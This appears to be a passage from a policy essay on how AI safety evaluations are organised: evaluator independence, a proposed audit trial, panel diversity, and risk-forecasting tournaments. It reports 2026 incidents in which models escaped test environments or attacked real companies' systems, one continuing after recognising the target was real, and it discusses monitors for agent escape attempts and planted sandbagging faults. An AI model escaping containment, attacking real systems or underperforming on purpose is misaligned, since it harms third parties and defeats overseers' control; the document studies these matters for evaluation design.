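Even with good access, an outsider may not know what to ask for. An engineer who has worked on a model for a year may remember an odd result that no document mentions. The direction of a developer's bias also depends on the test. A high score on puzzles helps to sell a model, so OpenAI had a reason to look for faults that made the score too low. It has less reason to look for faults in a test that make a model seem more honest than it is. Insiders' knowledge is most useful when outsiders can obtain it without letting the company decide which errors to look for.

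### A trial for AI audits

The evidence is strongest for combining reforms so that someone other than the developer appoints and pays the evaluator and another team repeats part of the work. Refusing a company's money seems to do less on its own than one would expect from the debate about AI evaluators. METR took no fee and still worried about future invitations, while Epoch took OpenAI's money and published a disappointing score, though these are only two cases. The drug studies and the limits on the Hugging Face investigation give good reason to let evaluators choose some of their own questions. The only evidence for the right to publish is the example of ARC Prize, whose two labelled scores let readers correct a misleading comparison.

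A trial could separate some of these effects, which the Gujarat experiment could not do. The organisers would take 100 specific safety claims from several developers' published safety cases, because developers asked to volunteer claims would offer the ones they were sure of. Each claim would have a pass mark, such as a monitoring system catching at least 95% of an agent's attempts to leave its test environment.

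For each claim, the organisers would toss two coins. The first would decide whether the developer picks the evaluator from an approved list or the organisers draw one from the same list by lot. The second would decide whether the evaluator knows in advance that another team will repeat the test. That team would repeat all 100 tests either way. Every evaluator would get the same access and the same fee from a central pool, so pay could not explain any differences.

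The main result would be how often an evaluator passes a claim that fails when the second team tests it. If the rates were the same as in Gujarat, there would be about 14 or 15 false passes among the 50 claims whose evaluators the developers had picked, and three among the other 50. A difference that large would be hard to attribute to chance. A difference half as large could easily go undetected, so the organisers might have to run the trial for several years. They would also need to spread the claims across many companies and evaluators, because 100 claims from three companies, tested by four evaluators, would provide much less evidence than 100 unrelated claims.

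Both teams could miss the same fault, so the organisers could secretly train a fault into some of the test models, such as doing badly on purpose, and see which evaluators report it. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar idea from economic theory, in which whoever pays an inspector occasionally changes something to see whether the inspector reports it.

An easier first step, which needs no cooperation from developers, is to gather published test results that have a pass mark and count how many fall just on the passing side, as the particle readings did in Gujarat. A cluster there would be grounds for suspicion but not proof, since a company may improve a model until it passes and then stop. The economists could rule out that explanation only because they had the repeat readings.

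The trial's questions would still come from developers, and the drug studies suggest that much of the bias may enter through the choice of questions. The organisers could therefore pay half of the evaluators for an extra week to test something of their own choice. If these evaluators kept finding serious faults that none of the 100 claims covered, that would be a strong reason to give every evaluator the extra week.

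## Does a more diverse set of assessors give better evidence?

Diversity among assessors, meaning differences in training, assumptions and methods, is supposed to make their errors less alike, so that one catches what another misses. Independence removes a reason to distort findings, but it doesn't prevent shared errors. If ten evaluators had all learned to test models in the same way, and their training overlooked one kind of failure, they would probably all miss it, even if the company had neither chosen nor paid them and they were free to publish.

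### The arithmetic of shared mistakes

Suppose several assessors estimate the same number, such as the share of an agent's escape attempts that a monitoring system will catch. Each assessor's error has variance s², a measure of how widely the errors spread. The correlation between any two assessors' errors is r, which is 0 if their errors are unrelated and 1 if they always err together. The average of n judgements then has a variance of

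s²(r + (1 − r)/n)

Adding assessors shrinks (1 − r)/n towards zero but does not change r. The table shows examples with s² = 1 and invented correlations.

| Panel | Correlation of errors | Variance of the average |
|---|---|---|
| One assessor | none | 1.00 |
| Ten similar assessors | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| A hundred similar assessors | 0.6 | 0.60 |
| Two dissimilar assessors | 0.1 | 0.55 |
| Nine similar assessors and one outsider | 0.6 among the nine, 0.1 with the outsider | 0.55 |

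In this case, two people who think differently do better than a hundred who think alike. Replacing one member of the ten-person panel with an outsider helps as much as replacing the whole panel with that pair.

A small difference in ability can cancel this advantage. If the two dissimilar assessors' typical errors are more than about 8% larger (an error variance above about 1.16 each), the average of the ten similar assessors is more accurate. Averaging also can't remove a bias that everyone shares. If every assessor puts the monitor's catch rate ten points too high, the average will be ten points too high.

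### Can a varied team beat the best individuals?

Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, made the bolder claim that a team picked at random can beat a team of the best performers. According to the University of Michigan's *Diverse group is the best solution for problem-solving tasks*, they used "diversity" to mean differences in how people represent a problem and search for solutions, not necessarily differences of race, gender or age.

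Hong and Page tested the idea in a computer simulation with 2,000 points arranged in a circle, each with its own value. A simulated problem solver is a list of three different numbers from 1 to 20. A solver with the list 3, 8, 15 looks three places ahead and moves there if the value is higher, then looks eight places ahead, and so on until none of its three steps leads to a higher value. A teammate then continues from that point. Out of 6,840 possible solvers, ten random ones together found higher values than the ten with the best individual scores. Hong and Page thought this happened because the best solvers resemble one another and so get stuck in the same places.

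They also offered a theorem, which the mathematician Abigail Thompson, in *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), called trivial once its errors were corrected. The theorem assumes that every solver sometimes fails alone, that all of them together always succeed, and that extra copies of the best solver add nothing. It follows almost immediately that the full set beats any number of copies of the best solver. The proof also needs an unlimited supply of identical copies of solvers. Thompson gives an example in which fifty solvers are picked from only six types, so many of them are identical, and no employer or funder can duplicate people in this way.

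Thompson reproduced the simulation's result but attributed it to randomness. When she built teams whose members were as different as possible by Hong and Page's own measure, they did worse than the median of 200 random teams. *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem* (2023) changes the assumptions to make what it presents as a fair comparison, and derives a theorem that ability trumps diversity. *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving* replicates the models and concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability, but that the models don't reliably show when.

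Another difference between Hong and Page's teams and panels that judge AI safety is that the simulated solvers can all see immediately whether a new point is better than the old one. An interpretability researcher and a lawyer who disagree about whether a company's safety argument holds cannot look up the answer.

Studies of human groups are a better guide to which panels should be mixed. *When Does Diversity Trump Ability (and Vice Versa) in Group Decision Making?* summarises earlier research in which diversity mattered more than individual ability when people estimated a quantity, but ability mattered more when the problem was technical and difficult. A mixed panel may therefore be good at estimating how often hospital staff will ignore a warning from an AI system. Engineers who know test harnesses well are better placed to find out whether one is discarding a model's reasoning, as the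 ARC-AGI-3 harness did.

### Rival approaches and outside critics

The philosopher Kevin Zollman argued in 2010 that a scientific community benefits from diversity only if that diversity lasts long enough. He simulated scientists who choose between two methods, try them and share their results, as in Holman and Bruner's later model of industry funding. If everyone sees every result immediately, a run of unlucky results can lead them all to abandon the better method, and nobody is left to collect the data that would correct the mistake. Communities that share fewer results, or have more stubborn members, take longer to settle on a method but more often choose the better one. Communities that share few results and also have stubborn members may never settle on either.

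One of Zollman's examples is research on stomach ulcers. After a large study in 1954 failed to find bacteria in patients' stomachs, most researchers dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers until the 1980s, when it turned out to be right. Many AI safety researchers similarly seem to have lost interest in mathematical theories of agents after MIRI gave up on them. One group's failure is weak evidence that nobody else will succeed, so a funder might pay a few people to continue. *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving* extends the argument to other models, including Hong and Page's.

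How assessors are grouped may also matter. Gomez and Lazer (2019), in *Clustering knowledge and dispersing abilities enhances collective problem solving in a network*, found that simulated people with different abilities did best when mixed together. When people differed in what they knew, keeping similar people together worked better in the long run because it preserved the population's variety. If that holds for grant evaluators, giving sociologists their own panel could be better than putting one sociologist on every panel. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's three panels are a partial example, though their members confer. The finding also lends some support to John Wentworth's plan to train new theorists apart from the existing field.

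Helen Longino, a philosopher of science, has argued since 1990 that scientists seldom notice the assumptions they all share, so they need critics who don't share them. Engineers might agree that a monitor is good enough if it catches 95% of an agent's escape attempts. A nurse who has watched colleagues silence an alarm that rings forty times a night would ask about the false alarms. Her question changes what the panel measures, a benefit the variance formula leaves out. Longino argues that such critics also need a place to speak and standards that both sides accept, and that the community has to change its views when the criticism is good.

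### What happened when different people judged AI risk

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the largest comparison so far, the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, held from June to October 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on dangers to humanity and "superforecasters", people with a record of accurate predictions over short periods. The comparison in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* implies that the superforecasters put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at about 1% and the experts put it at 6%. Participants gave AI the highest risk of any cause.

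The organisers hoped that the two groups would persuade each other, but large disagreements remained. The result may be weak evidence about whether argument can change minds, because one participant later reported that "barely any arguing happened", at least in their subgroup, and denied that most superforecasters had engaged with the arguments in any depth.

In a second study, superforecasters assessed a single argument. Joe Carlsmith of Open Philanthropy had written a report on whether power-seeking AI could cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He broke the argument into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. Good Judgment, a forecasting company, had superforecasters do the same, first alone and then with a chance to challenge each other. Carlsmith compares the results in *Superforecasting the premises in “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*.

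| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, May 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| People can build AI that plans and understands its situation | 65% | 80% |
| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making it attractive to use | 40% | 58% |
| Some systems seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% |
| All of humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% |
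| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% |
| All six, overall estimate | 5% | 1% |

Multiplying the first three rows gives about 21% for Carlsmith and 42% for the superforecasters, so they thought it twice as likely as he did that people would have reason to build AI that is hard to make safe. Multiplying the last three gives about 25% for Carlsmith and 0.5% for the superforecasters. They agreed fairly well about the technology but expected very different consequences. They also disagreed about values, since, as Carlsmith points out, the final premise is largely a question of ethics.

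Carlsmith moved his estimate somewhat towards the superforecasters', but not far. He already knew that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did, the superforecasters' written arguments hadn't persuaded him much, and he was unsure how far to trust their record on such distant questions. Their estimate also depends on how it is calculated. Multiplying their six medians gives about 0.2%, a fifth of the overall estimate they gave directly.

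The Forecasting Research Institute tried harder to get people to engage with each other in April and May 2023. It recruited 11 people who were very worried about AI and 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. Over eight weeks, the participants read, held video calls and looked for "cruxes", questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds about how much risk AI poses between now and 2100. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

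Afterwards, the sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2100 had risen from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned group's had fallen from 25% to 20%. A catastrophe here meant extinction or a collapse from which humanity never recovers. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, but three of them attributed this to policymakers and the public beginning to take notice of AI risk after GPT-4's release.

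Each group could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the gap. The sceptics started from the assumption that the world usually changes slowly. The concerned group thought of the many large animals that died out when a more intelligent species, humans, arrived, and was also more willing to trust an argument with many theoretical steps.

The 22 participants probably held fewer than 22 independent opinions. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and others in effective altruism referred the concerned participants. In both groups, one highly informative crux was whether the participants' own peers would change their minds by 2030. The Institute thinks people would mostly take such a change as a sign of new evidence. That is reasonable, but it also means that members of a group would tend to change their minds together. In the formula, their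 r is well above zero.

### How the short-term forecasts turned out

The outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions are now known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports the probability each group had given to the actual results of four tests of AI progress.

| Test | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
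| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Both groups underestimated progress, the superforecasters by more. Averaging the two groups' forecasts would have improved on the superforecasters' own, but the result would still have been too low. For the Olympiad, no average of the two figures could have been higher than 8.6%. All four results reflect the same rapid improvement in AI models, though, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than to four.

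Both groups were also wrong about climate technology, but there they expected too much progress rather than too little. In 2024 hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines removed 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while superforecasters had expected 320,000 and experts 600,000. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both areas, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Their better AI forecasts may therefore owe as much to general optimism about technology as to a special understanding of AI.

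Across all the resolved questions, the groups were nearly equal in accuracy. The median of everyone's forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual. But individual forecasters failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumes nothing will change and another that extends the current trend. Many questions were about slow trends or unlikely events that didn't occur, which those formulas predict well.

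These results don't show whose views on extinction to believe, because participants' accuracy on the short-term questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks. The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether Nick Bostrom will by then affirm that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%.

### Four developers and one contractor

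Assessors can also share a mistake because they rely on the same supplier. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and Google all disclosed that their models had broken into real organisations' systems during hacking tests. All four had used the security testing company Irregular. It confirmed that the breaches were part of the same issue and said it had told the developers in late July, according to Constantin (2026), in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*. (OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face separately, after exploiting an unknown software flaw to get out of their test environment.)

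Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains what went wrong. Models had to break into a fictional company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. According to Anthropic's instructions, the test had no internet connection, but it did have one because of a misunderstanding with Irregular. One fictional company had the same name as a real website. When Claude Opus 4.7 couldn't reach its intended target, it attacked the real company and got into a database with several hundred rows of live data. Neither Anthropic nor Irregular had noticed the open connection.

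Hamit (2026) reported in *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* that a Meta AI model exploited a weakness in another company's online service. Google's Gemini guessed passwords to enter three companies' systems in May, according to TechRadar's *Google’s Gemini hacked three companies during Irregular AI ‘capture-the-flag’ testing*.

Constantin points out that four companies losing control of four models would show something about what AI can do, while one badly configured test environment mainly shows a problem with a supplier. Counting the four announcements as four separate failures of containment would therefore overestimate the evidence. The announcements do provide separate evidence about the models. Opus 4.7 continued its attack after recognising that the target was real, but a newer Anthropic research model stopped, and Google says Gemini stopped in all three cases.

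Anthropic said it uses outside partners partly because they offer more varied tests than it could build alone. Each developer may well have gained variety by hiring Irregular, but the industry lost some because its leading companies hired the same firm. Different terms of appointment or pay would probably not have helped, since a contractor hired by a government can also forget to close a connection.

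After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic searched 141,006 test runs for signs of internet access and found its own incidents. So a new question led to the discovery, even though Anthropic's own staff asked it. A public list of each developer's testing contractors would help outsiders see earlier when developers depend on the same one. In August, Irregular declined to tell a reporter whether the flaw had affected other clients (Martin, 2026, *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*). Google's incidents became public six weeks later.

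Assessors who examine different subjects are unlikely to notice each other's mistakes. According to ITPro, OpenAI wants assessors with "diverse expertise and approaches", but it has given its first four mostly different subjects. Apollo Research's question, whether OpenAI's safeguards would catch a model secretly working against its developers, overlaps a little with METR's work on monitoring. Dividing the subjects gives OpenAI wider coverage, but it would have to give two assessors the same question to learn whether their errors differ.

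### What a mixed panel costs

Diverse panels take time. The adversarial collaboration took well over 1,000 hours of participants' work, if the medians are typical, and barely narrowed the disagreement. A company that has to decide within days whether to stop a dangerous test can't wait eight weeks. According to *The more the merrier?*, coordination also takes more effort as a team grows, and larger groups may do worse on complex problems when nobody can easily demonstrate that an answer is correct. Many claims about AI safety are hard to demonstrate in this way.

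Losing expertise matters more when few people understand a subject. If only six people can tell whether a method for reading a model's internal states works, replacing three of them with people from other fields will probably add more error than it removes. The organisers could instead keep the six for the technical question and ask others what the result means for a hospital or a power company.

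An organisation can also appoint an outsider for appearances. In the ten-person panel above, an equally able outsider cuts the variance from 0.64 to 0.55. If she defers to her colleagues until her errors match theirs, the variance returns to 0.64 and the panel only looks more varied. If the panel reports its median, her view may barely affect the result even if she doesn't defer. She can have more influence if everyone records a judgement before the discussion and the panel publishes the individual answers.

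Organisers should also be clear about what kind of diversity they want. *Multiple diversity concepts and their ethical-epistemic implications* warns that confusing different concepts of diversity leads to unjustified conclusions. A panel that resembles the general population may have a better claim to speak for the people an AI system affects. But if its members all learned about AI from the same course, their technical errors may be as similar as those of any other panel.

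### When to leave a disagreement alone

The two groups in the collaboration ended with medians of 0.12% and 20%. The ordinary average of these medians is about 10%, and their geometric mean (the square root of their product) is about 1.5%. Neither matches the typical view in either group, and the choice between them changes the combined estimate more than sixfold.

A decision-maker learns more from what the two groups disagree about. The concerned participants and the sceptics gave similar odds, 40% and 30%, that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years. They disagreed mostly about timing. The concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics by 2450. A government deciding whether to prepare now should therefore ask how quickly AI could gain that much power and how society would respond, rather than ask for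 another estimate of the total risk.

Disagreement can also point to a useful test. Among the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find, by 2030, that AI had developed dangerous abilities such as copying itself and avoiding shutdown. Even learning the answer would be expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of participants by only about 5%, from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. But the sceptics said that real demonstrations would change their minds more than theory would. The Hugging Face attack was a real demonstration of some dangerous behaviour, though it doesn't settle the question about copying and shutdown. Asking the same 22 people for new estimates would be an easy way to learn whether the attack changed their views.

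Sometimes the disagreement doesn't affect the decision. One sceptic thought that a 1% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies as a 25% chance. If both groups would support the same safeguard, its designers don't need to wait for them to agree on a probability.

### A fair comparison

A fair test would compare diverse panels with more uniform ones matched for ability, time, pay and access. An analyst could run a first version with the tournament's records, using half of the 38 resolved questions to measure each participant's accuracy. The analyst would then assemble thousands of imaginary panels of ten, some with only superforecasters, some with only experts and some with five of each, all with the same average accuracy. The next step would be to check whether the mixed panels' medians were closer to the truth on the other 19 questions. The analyst could also calculate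 r within and between the groups, to replace the invented correlations with real ones. With so few questions, only a large difference would be convincing.

Model evaluation needs its own trial, because evaluators have to find faults as well as estimate probabilities. The organisers would give three kinds of five-person panel the same AI systems, some with secretly planted faults. The first kind would have strong evaluators with similar training, and the second would have equally strong evaluators from different fields. Evaluators in the third would also come from different fields but be slightly weaker, since a real organiser may struggle to find equally able people in every field. All evaluators would report their findings separately before any discussion.

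The organisers should score the panel's joint verdict and also count the faults that at least one member finds. If each of five members independently has a 30% chance of finding a fault, at least one of them will find it 83% of the time. If they all find and miss the same faults, the chance is still 30%. A joint verdict could hide this difference, because four members who missed a fault can outvote the one who found it.
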